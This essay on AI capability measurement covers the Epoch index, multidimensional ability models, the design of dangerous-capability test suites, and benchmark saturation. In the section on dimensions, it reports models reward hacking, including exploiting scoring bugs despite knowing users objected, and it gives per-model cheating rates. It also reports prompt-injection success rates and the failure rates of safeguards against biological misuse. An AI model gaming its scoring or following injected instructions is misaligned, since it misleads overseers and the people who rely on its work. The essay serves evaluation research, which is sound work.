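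For the published index, Epoch rescaled the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, which makes one unit in the paper equal to roughly 24 points on the index. The choice of scale is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Epoch also refits the whole index whenever new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it.

With one capability number per model, the formula explained about 86% of the variance in scores. It predicted results better on widely used benchmarks than on those with few scores. Epoch also computed each benchmark's correlation with the index. The correlations range from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90, but they are somewhat inflated because the index is calculated from these same benchmarks.

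Developers can inflate their models' scores on an index by training for its benchmarks. To check for this, Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities twice, once from benchmarks that leading AI companies report and once from benchmarks that they don't. The first set gave values 0.12 units higher on average, or about 3 index points. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps of that size, so the gap is not good evidence of inflation. Epoch does see some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than other developers.

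The choice of benchmarks also acts as a set of weights. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without adding any information. They also think their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

### Several abilities per model

Fitting a single ability cannot reveal that it merges two separate ones, as *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) points out. A multidimensional item response model allows for several. Each AI model gets a list of abilities θ₁, θ₂ and so on, and each benchmark gets a weight a₁, a₂ and so on for each ability:

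expected score = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … − d)

A biology benchmark might have a large weight on scientific knowledge and a small one on coding. The term d sets how high the weighted sum of abilities must be for the expected score to pass 50%.

This formula is compensatory, which means that a strong skill can make up for a weak one. A non-compensatory formula multiplies the chances of success on each skill instead, so a task needs all of them:

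expected score = σ(θ₁ − d₁) × σ(θ₂ − d₂)

Take a task that draws equally on biology and coding, and measure each skill by its distance from what the task demands. These invented models show how far the two formulas can disagree:

| Coding | Biology | Compensatory | Non-compensatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| +2 | −2 | 50% | 10% |
| +4 | −2 | 88% | 12% |
| +2 | +2 | 98% | 78% |

In the compensatory column, a model that is weak at biology can reach 88% by getting better at coding. In the non-compensatory column, the same improvement barely raises the score, but removing the weakness in biology raises it from 10% to 78%. Rule-out tests assume that strength in one skill can't make up for weakness in another. For example, when Anthropic treats a biological skill as necessary for making a novel weapon, it assumes that no amount of coding ability could replace that skill. If skills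 do compensate for one another, a model's failure on such a test is much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

Profiles also have a problem that the single index avoids. Suppose a model has 4 in coding and 2 in biology. We could describe it equally well as having an average of 3 and a tilt towards coding of 1, because for any weights

4a₁ + 2a₂ = 3(a₁ + a₂) + 1(a₁ − a₂)

Both descriptions predict identical scores, so the data cannot show which pair of abilities is real. Requiring all weights to be positive rules out some alternatives, but not necessarily all.

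One remedy is to decide in advance which abilities each question needs. *Beyond Scores* (2026) does this for 35 fine-grained abilities, using 41 models' answers to questions from three mathematics benchmarks. The other is to have a computer find the dimensions and let researchers name them afterwards. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* argues that such dimensions are products of the analysis, whereas data can contradict a structure that researchers fixed beforehand.

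### A four-axis version of the index

In September 2026, researchers extended the ECI to four abilities to place people and AI models on the same scale, and used a computer to find the axes. Most people do almost perfectly on simple visual puzzles and score near chance on graduate science questions, while many AI models do the reverse, so no single ordering of difficulty works for both.

The researchers used a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each ability rather than one best estimate. They added nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as test-takers. They started each curve at the score expected from random guessing, such as 25% on a test with four options per question.

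They named the four axes after the benchmarks that depend most purely on each:

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | The best AI models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT (visual puzzles) | Probably above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA (graduate science), FrontierMath, and the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP | Probably above every group |
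| Agentic capabilities | GBAEval, the Remote Labor Index and SWE-Bench Pro (long tasks) | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question-answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other old tests | Apparently below people |

The fourth comparison is an artefact, because the eight benchmarks that most purely define that axis were last run on models from mid-2024 or earlier, so the table has no results for frontier models on them.

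The studies of the general factor had no benchmarks on weapons. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone make weapons, and in this analysis it falls on the same science axis as ordinary graduate science. This supports the expectation that such knowledge rises with general scientific ability, but it doesn't show that models can use the knowledge. Chemists with doctorates scored only 43% on the chemistry part of WMDP, against 81% for the best model, and the researchers think the axis reflects breadth of recall more than the ability to do science.

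Only 6% of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks contained a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores. With so little data, repeated runs of the same calculation produced two different sets of axes, so the researchers added two assumptions. The first, a strict rule, was that a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist at everything, and a committee is at least as good as any one of its members. The second, which the data could override, was that each release in a family, such as the Claude Opus line, improves on the last, and improves more after a longer gap.

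They then compared versions by how well each predicted scores that it had not seen. Higher is better, and the final version is the zero point:

| Version | Predictive score | Sets of axes found |
|---|---|---|
| One axis | −1,000 ± 33 | 1 |
| Three axes, both assumptions | −191 ± 14 | 2 |
| Four axes, no assumptions | −107 ± 18 | 2 |
| Four axes, ordering of people only | −109 ± 17 | 2 |
| Four axes, both assumptions | 0 | 1 |

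Most of the gain comes from using several axes instead of one, and the assumptions mainly make the answer stable. The gain is large, but the comparison included people and the puzzles that people find easy, which a single axis cannot fit. It therefore doesn't show how much four axes would help with AI models alone, where Zhu found only a small gain from using several factors.

The axes were consistent across all ten runs of the final version, but four runs placed the groups of people differently, mainly on the agentic axis. Those runs also moved 18 older or small models but left the frontier models in place. In them, the best models had nearly overtaken every group of people at agentic tasks but were still below the average adult in fluid intelligence. Both solutions fit the scores equally well, so only more human results can resolve what the human comparison means.

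The researchers also tried formulas in which strength in one skill does not fully make up for weakness in another. The non-compensatory calculation did not converge. A mixed formula, which adds interactions between skills to the weighted sum, converged only under heavy constraints and made worse predictions. These results are weak evidence that skills compensate for one another, because a whole-benchmark score averages over many questions and can hide the fact that each question needs several skills at once.

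### Whether ten points always mean the same thing

Epoch describes the index as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Epoch adds that other quantities need not change linearly with the index. When the index launched, for example, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the equal steps come from the assumed curve. On the logistic curve, a rise from 50% to 60% is a gain of 0.41 in log-odds and a rise from 90% to 97% is a gain of 1.28, about three times as large. If scores rose in a straight line with ability, the second gain would be smaller than the first. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line that levels off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted their data about as well as the logistic curve. Both curves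 put the scores in the same order, but the data give little reason to prefer one curve's distances between scores over the other's.

People's impressions sometimes differ from the index too. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 scored about 0.6 units above GPT-3, and GPT-5 scored about 1 unit above GPT-4, although many people found the second improvement less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made that improvement feel smaller, or that the estimates for older models are unreliable. Lewis thinks the relative sizes are simply products of the modelling assumptions.

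Lewis accepts that the choice of curve makes little difference to the overall results. The models' index values have a correlation of about 0.97 with their ranks. He is more worried that benchmarks change along with the models they measure. By his calculation, benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones, and many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. A model that is especially good at these tasks may score higher partly because the index now includes more of them. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since newer benchmarks might just be better at separating models, in which case the formula would handle them correctly.

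Other methods have their own drawbacks. A Rasch model uses only questions with equal slopes, so each extra unit of ability adds the same amount to the log-odds of a correct answer, much as an extra 100 points in a chess rating gives the same advantage against any opponent. But equal steps in ability to answer those questions may not match equal steps in the skill they are meant to measure. Mokken scaling drops the assumption that all the curves have the same shape. It suits more kinds of data, but it can only rank models.

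A commenter on Lewis's post replied that nearly everyone who works on these measures already agrees with him. That seems right as far as the theory goes, and many uses of the index don't require every point to be an equal step. Ranking models requires only their order, and an evaluator can convert an index value back into expected scores on particular benchmarks, as Epoch does. The criticism matters more for claims about speed, because "progress has doubled" means nothing unless the steps are equal.

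### What one number can hide

Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index value even if it is very capable in its field. Suppose a model performs at level 165 in hacking and at 130 in everything else. With slopes of 0.15, it would score 82%, 10% and less than 1% on the three general benchmarks in the earlier example, and 50% on a hacking benchmark of difficulty 165. If the evaluator holds the difficulties and slopes fixed, the single capability that best fits all four scores is about 131. The hacking result raises the index by only about one point, because an index high enough to match it would predict much higher scores on the general benchmarks than the model achieved.

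Something similar shows up in Epoch's published data. These pairs of models have almost the same index value:

| Model | ECI | Benchmark | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | 144.25 | FrontierMath | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini (high) | 144.11 | FrontierMath | 20% |
| Falcon-180B | 114.00 | GSM8K (school maths) | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (7B) | 113.60 | GSM8K (school maths) | 84% |

These are gaps in mathematics, where a wrong estimate does little harm. Equal index values could hide gaps of the same size in biology or hacking.

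The formula offers a way to find such gaps if someone has run the relevant test. In the invented case, a model with an index of 131 should score less than 1% on the hacking benchmark, so a score of 50% would stand out. Ho and colleagues used this kind of comparison to look for specialisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which tests image understanding, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

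Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, on the same scale as the general one. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as we would expect from a model with a general index of 160. Epoch requires only two benchmarks in a domain to compute its index, which is little evidence for a decision about safeguards.

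Neither these indices nor a four-axis profile can reveal a skill that no benchmark in the table measures. The 38 benchmarks in the original paper included one test of hacking, Cybench, and none about biological weapons. Most models also scored near the bottom on Cybench, where the curve is flat, so large differences in ability produce almost identical scores.

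## Choosing the tests for a suite that covers many domains

An index or a profile can only summarise the tests in its table, so someone has to choose those tests. An evaluation suite is a collection of tests planned to cover several capability domains. Its designer has to decide on the dimensions, the number of tests for each, their difficulty, the people to compare models with, the questions to keep private and the tests to repeat on every new model.

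A designer who doesn't choose which dimensions to measure ends up with whatever tests already exist, and those mostly cover maths, coding and general knowledge. This is roughly why most studies of the general factor include no tests on weapons.

### Starting from harms

Frontier safety frameworks start from harms. Someone lists the ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, identifies the skills each would take, and looks for tests of those skills. Outside organisations have built suites the same way. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes one by Concordia AI, which tracks models from 15 developers in four domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

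The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a public record of safety tests run by Gray Swan, an American AI security company. Its 17 benchmarks cover nine risk areas. Gray Swan classes four as catastrophic (chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and five as general (security, data protection, harmful content, human–AI interaction and bias).

This approach gives every test a purpose, and evaluators know in advance what a bad result would mean. But a harm missing from the list gets no test, and lists differ. Gray Swan lists manipulation as a catastrophic risk, but it isn't one of Concordia's four domains. Some harms also require the same skills. Better coding may raise a model's scores on both hacking and computational biology, and an evaluator who treats these as separate discoveries will count one improvement twice.

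### Starting from human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) instead takes its dimensions from psychology, using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The theory arranges human abilities in three layers, with dozens of narrow skills at the bottom, about 16 broad abilities in the middle and a general factor at the top.

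"A Definition of AGI" tests ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 just under 60%.

A list like this can expose weaknesses that a list of harms would miss. Many models score zero on long-term storage, for example, because they retain nothing new between sessions. But the theory describes people, and Ilić and Gignac found that the groups of abilities psychologists expect didn't fit the language models they tested. None of the ten domains corresponds to a capability threshold, either.

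Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A model that scores 90% on speed and 0% on storage gets the same nine points from those two abilities as a model with the scores reversed, although a slow system can still learn and one without storage can't. Reynolds sees general intelligence as a "homeostatic property cluster", meaning a set of abilities together with mechanisms that keep them working when something disturbs them, and would give more weight to abilities that the others depend on.

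His own illustrative weights don't solve the problem. They range from 14% for reasoning to 6% for speed, and they lower storage from 10% to 7%. A model with full marks on everything except storage, where it has zero, would score 90% with equal weights and 93% with his. The example profile in his paper scores 69.5 with equal weights and 71.3 with his. Any weighted sum lets strong abilities make up for a missing one. If an ability is too important for others to make up for, the evaluator should report it separately or set a minimum score for it.

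Reynolds also objects to testing each model once. A model might score 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow in a new session. One of his remedies is to repeat all ten tests under changed conditions, such as after a delay or without a tool, and correlate the new list of scores with the old one. With r̄ as the average correlation over several such changes (he averages them on a transformed scale), his stability index is

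pCSI = (1 + r̄)/2

A value of 1 means that the pattern of strengths and weaknesses stayed the same. But a correlation ignores the overall level, so a model whose ten scores all fell by half would still get a 1. An evaluator would have to report the drop in scores next to the index. Reynolds also proposes indices for retaining taught facts and for correcting errors, and offers all the indices, including this one, as ideas for laboratories to try.

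### Rating what each task demands

Both approaches described so far label a whole benchmark with one domain, although most questions require several skills. Jo and Wilson describe a method from educational testing, the cognitive diagnostic model, which labels each question with the skills it requires. For instance, the question "3 + 4 − 1" requires addition and subtraction. In one version, a test-taker needs every listed skill. Test-takers with all the skills answer correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip, and everyone else answers correctly with probability g, the chance of a lucky guess or a shortcut. In another version, any one of the listed skills is enough.

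Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation*, replaced these yes-or-no labels with graded scales. They wrote 18 rubrics for demands such as reasoning and specialised knowledge and had a language model use them to rate individual questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time. They applied the method to 15 language models and 63 tasks.

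Suppose a question rates 4 for chemistry and 2 for planning. A model with ability 3 in chemistry and 5 in planning will probably fail it, and the evaluator can see from the ratings that chemistry is the likely reason. Evaluators can also use the ratings to forecast performance on a task that no model has attempted, as long as someone can rate the task. Zhou and colleagues found that these forecasts were more accurate than those from models trained directly on the text of the questions, especially for new tasks and benchmarks.

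The ratings also show what a benchmark actually covers. A "reasoning" test whose questions mostly rate high for knowledge is largely a knowledge test, and one whose questions all rate 2 for reasoning can't distinguish between models above that level. The main weakness is that the language model doing the rating may misjudge the demands of tasks it couldn't do itself, and those tasks matter most for dangerous capabilities.

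### Extracting dimensions from scores

A designer can also run many tests and look for dimensions in the results. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Benchmarks to Skills* and found the eight factors that Zhu mentions. They used three prompts per task and had language models suggest names for the factors, such as "domain QA" and "precision and fidelity".

Some of the groupings are surprising. GPQA and TriviaQA are both question-answering tests, but GPQA belongs to a graduate-level reasoning factor and TriviaQA to one for understanding long documents. Symbolic arithmetic shares a factor with a test of faithful summaries, perhaps because both depend on getting exact details right. Two models with almost the same rating (1322 and 1316) on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' preferences, had quite different profiles.

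This method is most useful for finding redundant tests. If λ_jc is task j's loading on factor c, the share of the task's variance that the common factors explain is

h_j² = λ_j1² + λ_j2² + …

The remainder, 1 − h_j², is the task's uniqueness. A task with loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 on two factors has a uniqueness of 0.11, so adding it to a suite that already covers both would provide little new information. High uniqueness could mean that a task measures something new or that its scores are noisy. An evaluator can tell which by running the test twice, since noise won't repeat.

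Factor extraction can't reveal a danger that nobody tested for, and Maimon and colleagues don't claim that eight is the one correct number of factors. Extraction is therefore a poor way to decide what a suite should cover, though it works well for removing duplicate tests afterwards. Harms are a better starting point for a suite that has to inform decisions about safeguards. Demand ratings can then show what each candidate test covers, and the list of human abilities can suggest ones that nobody thought of as dangerous.

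### Whether a score measures what its name says

Construct validity is the extent to which a score reflects the ability it is named after. A mathematics benchmark has it if higher-scoring models are better at mathematics, including on problems that aren't in the benchmark. The obvious threats are wrong answer keys and questions the model saw in training. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* also cites evidence that changing the names in arithmetic problems can shift scores drastically, which shouldn't happen if the scores reflect skill at arithmetic.

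Kearns's study focuses on a less visible problem: if large models beat small ones on every test, a "reasoning" factor may mostly measure size. Ordinary factor analysis has no term for size, so its factors absorb it. Observational scaling laws, another method, use principal components of benchmark scores to predict performance on other tasks. This method has no term for measurement error, and its main component also turns out to represent size.

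Kearns's alternative gives size a place of its own. In simplified form, model m's level on ability k is

θ_mk = β_k log N_m + u_mk

and its score on test j is

score_mj = a_j1 θ_m1 + a_j2 θ_m2 + … + e_mj

N is the model's number of parameters, β is how quickly the ability grows with size, and e is measurement error. The term u is how far the model's ability is above or below what its size predicts. Two models of the same size have the same first term, so any difference in their ability comes from u, which reflects things like data and training.

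Kearns compared the methods on Open LLM Leaderboard results for parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning tasks. The new method fitted the data better than factor analysis on measures that penalise complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted held-out tests more accurately than the scaling-law method. A better fit doesn't prove that the remaining abilities are what their names suggest, as Hardy and colleagues showed when they shuffled questions between benchmarks. The new method also needs parameter counts, which developers of closed models rarely publish.

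A model that knows more virology simply because it is bigger is no less dangerous, so an evaluator should compare the whole of θ with a capability threshold. The evaluator can use the term u to judge whether "biology" is a separate dimension or another name for general capability.

### Dimensions that do not follow general capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) examined how closely scores on safety benchmarks track general capability. They gave each of several dozen models a general capability score, taken from the first principal component of ordinary benchmarks, and correlated it with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. Many of the correlations were high, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, a practice the paper calls safetywashing.

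The scoring rule alone can cause this. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model is 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and another is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, gives the first model 0.09 and the second 0.24 (lower is better). The Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy, so more capable models get better scores even if their calibration is no better. In the data from Ren and colleagues, the Brier score followed general capability closely, but a measure of the calibration gap alone did not.

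A test adds little to a suite if a capability index already predicts its scores, so the tests worth adding are those whose scores the index can't predict, provided that they give similar results when repeated.

Cheating, or reward hacking, is a good candidate for the suite. A model cheats when it exploits a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models exploited bugs in its scoring code even though they showed they knew users didn't want this, so the problem was not a lack of ability. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found the highest rates in Grok 4 and the lowest in Claude models, and found that reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards a model for successful solutions, substantially increased cheating. This training is also a major source of capability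 gains, so one might expect the most capable models to cheat most.

The Hazard Tracker's results don't follow that pattern. It runs agents through 25 scenarios and counts the share of runs in which they cheat. These figures come from Gray Swan and from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
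| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI's flagship has the lowest rate, and the rates of two Gemini models released six days apart differ by a factor of more than two. Training choices probably explain much of such large differences among recent models, though a proper test would correlate all 20 models' rates with a capability index.

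A second benchmark of cheating gives much higher figures. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 cheats 11% of the time, the next lowest rate is 39%, and models from the Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek families cheat 75% of the time or more. Any OpenAI model in that comparison must have cheated at least 39% of the time. The model versions may differ between the two benchmarks, but Opus 5.5 is in both, and its rate on CheatBench is more than double its rate on the first. Cheating rates depend on which temptations the evaluator sets up, so evaluators should use the same scenarios for every model and should not treat the percentage as a rate for real work.

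Safety also has more than one dimension. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model, and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the least resistant. Google has the best model in one of these tests and the worst in the other.

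The number of attempts matters as much as the percentage. GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against biological misuse fail in 2.9% of single attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 15 of them would succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 0.029)¹⁵ ≈ 36%

Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows why nobody should compare this 2.9% with Argon's 2.3%.

A model could also get a perfect safeguard score by refusing everything. For this reason, an index from Artificial Analysis tests legitimate requests as well as harmful ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026).

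### How many tests, and how difficult

With a single test for a dimension, nobody can separate the ability from the quirks of the test. More tests help, but only with errors that differ between them. If each test's error has an independent part with standard deviation e and a part with standard deviation c that all the tests share, the error in the average of K tests is

√(c² + e²/K)

With e = 6 points and c = 3, the error is 6.7 points for one test, 4.2 for four and 3.4 for sixteen. Even a thousand tests wouldn't bring it below 3. Three or four tests in different formats, such as written questions, a simulated laboratory and sessions with experts, are more useful than a dozen multiple-choice tests because varying the format can reduce c.

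A suite also needs questions at, below and well above the level of current models, because those that are far too easy or too hard reveal little. Item response models make this precise. For a question with slope a that the model answers correctly with probability P, the Fisher information, which measures how much the answer would reveal about the model's ability, is

I = a²P(1 − P)

| Slope | Difficulty relative to the model | Chance of success | Information |
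|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | equal | 50% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 3 units harder | 5% | 0.045 |
| 2 | equal | 50% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3 units harder | 0.2% | 0.01 |

The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Twenty-five questions of the kind in the first row give an error of 0.4 units. Reaching the same error with questions of the kind in the second row would take about 138.

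Adaptive testing uses this formula to choose questions during the test. The computer starts with a rough estimate of the model's ability, picks the question that is most informative at that level, updates the estimate from the answer, and repeats until it reaches a fixed number of questions. Stronger models get harder questions, but results are still comparable because ability is measured on a common scale.

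In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) tried adaptive testing on six language models, using 61 to 94 training snapshots of each. They estimated the difficulty and slope of the questions in six benchmarks from 102 other models' answers. To check validity, they used a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that targets the same ability. With ten questions per benchmark, the prediction was off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for an earlier method of choosing ten questions. Results also fluctuated much less between successive snapshots. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, adaptive testing gave more valid and more stable results than random selection with a fiftieth of the questions.

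The method tends to avoid questions with shallow slopes, many of which had wrong answer keys. Hofmann and colleagues also found that a separate ability scale for each benchmark worked better than one scale for all six, so the general factor does not justify merging the question banks.

Adaptive testing has a serious limitation for frontier models. It selects questions by difficulty, which evaluators estimate from earlier models' answers. If every earlier model failed a question, those answers don't show whether it was slightly too hard or far too hard. The method also selects questions only to place the model on an ability scale, so it may skip whole topics. An evaluator concerned about a particular danger should choose some questions in advance, including several near the capability threshold, and let the computer select the rest.

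### People to compare with

Without a human baseline, a score of 60% on a biology test is hard to interpret. The choice of people for the baseline depends on the capability threshold being tested. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns help for people with a basic technical background, so the useful comparison is between science graduates with and without the model. For CB-2, the comparison should be with leading specialists. The time limit, tools and pay also need to be realistic, or the people will do worse than they could and the model will look better than it is.

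Small samples make percentiles uncertain. Dyno had 57 participants in the RNA test. Even if they were a random sample of the specialists in question, the standard error of a 75th percentile would be

√(0.75 × 0.25/57) ≈ 0.057

so the score at that mark could really belong anywhere between about the 64th and the 86th percentile. With eight participants, the range would run from roughly the 45th percentile to the top. Expert time is expensive, so it makes sense to recruit enough people for a few important tests instead of a handful for every one.

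### What to keep private and what to repeat

Published questions can end up in training data, and a model may then recall an answer it couldn't have worked out. Gray Swan keeps its questions private and publishes the results, so outsiders can't check the questions for mistakes and have to trust the evaluator. Gray Swan (2026) says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and has full editorial control, but it also does private work for AI laboratories and developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. The published results include a poor one for Nvidia on prompt injection, which is some reassurance. A designer can reduce the need for trust by publishing a sample of questions and letting an independent reviewer inspect the rest. If a model does much better on the published sample than on equally hard private questions, the sample was probably in its training data.

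A model can find a shortcut during a test even if the test was kept secret beforehand. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that evaluators need to think more about loopholes in their tasks as models get better at solving problems. Evaluators should therefore read the records of a sample of successful runs before reporting a score.

Evaluators also need a fixed core of tests that every new model takes under the same settings. If they choose tests afresh for each release, a difference between models' scores may come from the choice of tests. Gray Swan aims to run each new release on its benchmarks, but coverage is uneven. The tracker has 78 model reports, but its test of biological safeguards covers only 54 models and its test of reward hacking only 20. GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results, while GPT-6.2 Sol, released on the same day, has nine, so their averages wouldn't be comparable.

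When evaluators change a test, they should run the old and new versions on several of the same models to link the two scales. They should do this early, because older models are useful for the comparison and developers may withdraw them. Repeating part of the core on an unchanged model also shows how much scores vary by chance, and whether abilities persist in the way Reynolds asks about.

### A small suite

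Thirteen tests would be enough for a useful suite:

| Part | Tests | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | Graduate-level science; long software tasks | Puts every model on a common scale |
| Biology | Laboratory troubleshooting; sequence design with unpublished data; graded sessions with experts | Informs a safeguard decision, with three formats so that one flaw is less likely to affect all of them |
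| Cybersecurity | Finding flaws in code; a multi-step attack on a simulated network | Could catch a specialist that a general index would miss |
| AI research | A short experiment; a project lasting several days | Shows whether skill on short tasks carries over to long ones |
| An unusual skill | Diagnosing faults in ships' engines | Shows whether gains reach a domain that developers probably haven't trained for |
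| Cheating | Ordinary tasks with planted loopholes | Capability scores don't predict it, and it shows which results need checking |
| Safeguards | Harmful requests under repeated attack; legitimate requests from the same fields | Measures protection and its cost together |

The two general tests and the cheating scenarios are cheap enough to run on every model. The expert sessions cost the most, so an evaluator could reserve them for models that do well on the other two biology tests. Human baselines matter most for biology and AI research, where the thresholds refer to what skilled people can do.

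The suite has no test of manipulation, which Gray Swan counts as a catastrophic risk. Adding one would mean recruiting people for the model to try to persuade, and a designer with a fixed budget would probably have to cut the expert sessions in biology to pay for it.

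## How tests stop distinguishing models when every domain improves

Testing one domain at a time works only while models can still score higher on each test. Improvements in general capability can raise scores in several domains at once, so a biology test, a hacking test and a test of AI research may all saturate within a few months of each other.

### How much a near-perfect score reveals

The Fisher information formula, slope² × p × (1 − p) per question, also applies to a whole benchmark whose questions are equally hard, with p as the expected score.

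On the logistic curve, where p is the probability of a correct answer, the expected score rises by slope × p(1 − p) for each extra point of ability. The score on a single answer has a variance of p(1 − p). Squaring the rise and dividing by the variance gives the formula, slope² × p(1 − p). Near the top of the curve, the rise becomes too small to detect against the random variation in answers.

For an invented test with 200 questions and a slope of 0.15, the formula gives:

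| Expected score | Information per question | Standard error of the ability estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0056 | 0.9 points |
| 68% | 0.0049 | 1.0 points |
| 90% | 0.0020 | 1.6 points |
| 99% | 0.0002 | 4.7 points |

When a model scores 99% on a test, each question provides about a twentieth as much information about its capability as when it scores 68%, so an evaluator would need about 22 times as many questions for the same precision. Suppose a new model is five points higher than an old one on a capability scale, and both take a 200-question test. If the old model scored 68%, the new one should score about 82%, which is 28 more right answers. If the old model scored 99%, the new one should get only one more right answer, and chance could easily produce or cancel that difference.

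### Why tests in several domains wear out together

Designers usually set a new test's difficulty with the best current models in mind. Tests from the same period therefore tend to be about equally hard for those models, whatever their subject. In this invented example, each test has a slope of 0.15 and a model's ability rises from 150 to 175 in every domain:

| Test | Difficulty | Score at 150 | Score at 175 | Information remaining |
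|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 140 | 82% | 99.5% | 3% |
| Hacking | 145 | 68% | 99% | 5% |
| AI research | 150 | 50% | 98% | 9% |

Because models improved in all three domains, the evaluator has to replace all three tests at once. If only hacking had improved, the other two tests would still distinguish models as well as before, and only the hacking test would need replacing.

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had saturated all of the company's current cyber evaluations, and that "we can no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression". Opus 4.6 had solved nearly every challenge in Cybench, a public hacking benchmark, when given 30 attempts at each.

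Allowing 30 attempts makes a test saturate sooner. A model that solves a challenge in one attempt out of ten has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 30. On single attempts, Opus 4.6 averaged 93% on Cybench, compared with 79% for Opus 4.5 and 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those scores still separated the three models but left little room for the next one to improve. On CyberGym, another cyber benchmark, Opus 4.6 scored only 66%, which is near the range where scores distinguish models best, so "saturated" describes Cybench much better than CyberGym. Apart from saturation, Anthropic was also concerned that the benchmarks were too narrow, because its staff had seen skills in internal testing that the benchmarks did not capture.

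Anthropic's tests of AI research became less useful with the same release. One suite asked the model to improve machine-learning code, and Opus 4.6 passed the thresholds on most of the tasks. For example, it made one training program 34 times faster, when the threshold was four times. Anthropic stopped using that suite. On a second suite, Opus 4.6 scored 0.61. If it had scored below 0.60, Anthropic would have ruled out that it could automate an entry-level researcher's work. Much higher scores are possible, so the suite can still compare models, but it can't rule out that ability in a model that passes the threshold.

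The biology tests were more informative. Opus 4.6 did better than earlier models across a set of biology tasks, and Anthropic warned that clearly ruling out the next threshold might soon be difficult or impossible. But in a trial with experts, Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and still made errors that would have ruined the work.

Other testers report the same problem with hacking benchmarks. David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said that his company's AI agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks (Constantin, 2026, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*). Armadin sells AI-driven security testing, so Slater has an interest in the claim, but it is consistent with Anthropic's Cybench results.

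Each replacement test needs specialists from its own field, since virologists, for example, can't check hacking challenges. An evaluator who has to replace one test a year can find a few experts and take time over it. Replacing tests in three fields at once requires three groups of experts, many of whom already have demanding jobs, and a bigger budget doesn't quickly increase their number.

### How common saturation is

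In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) give the most systematic count of saturated benchmarks. They recorded 14 properties of each of 60 text benchmarks and looked for those that were associated with saturation. Nearly half of the benchmarks, 29, had high or very high saturation.

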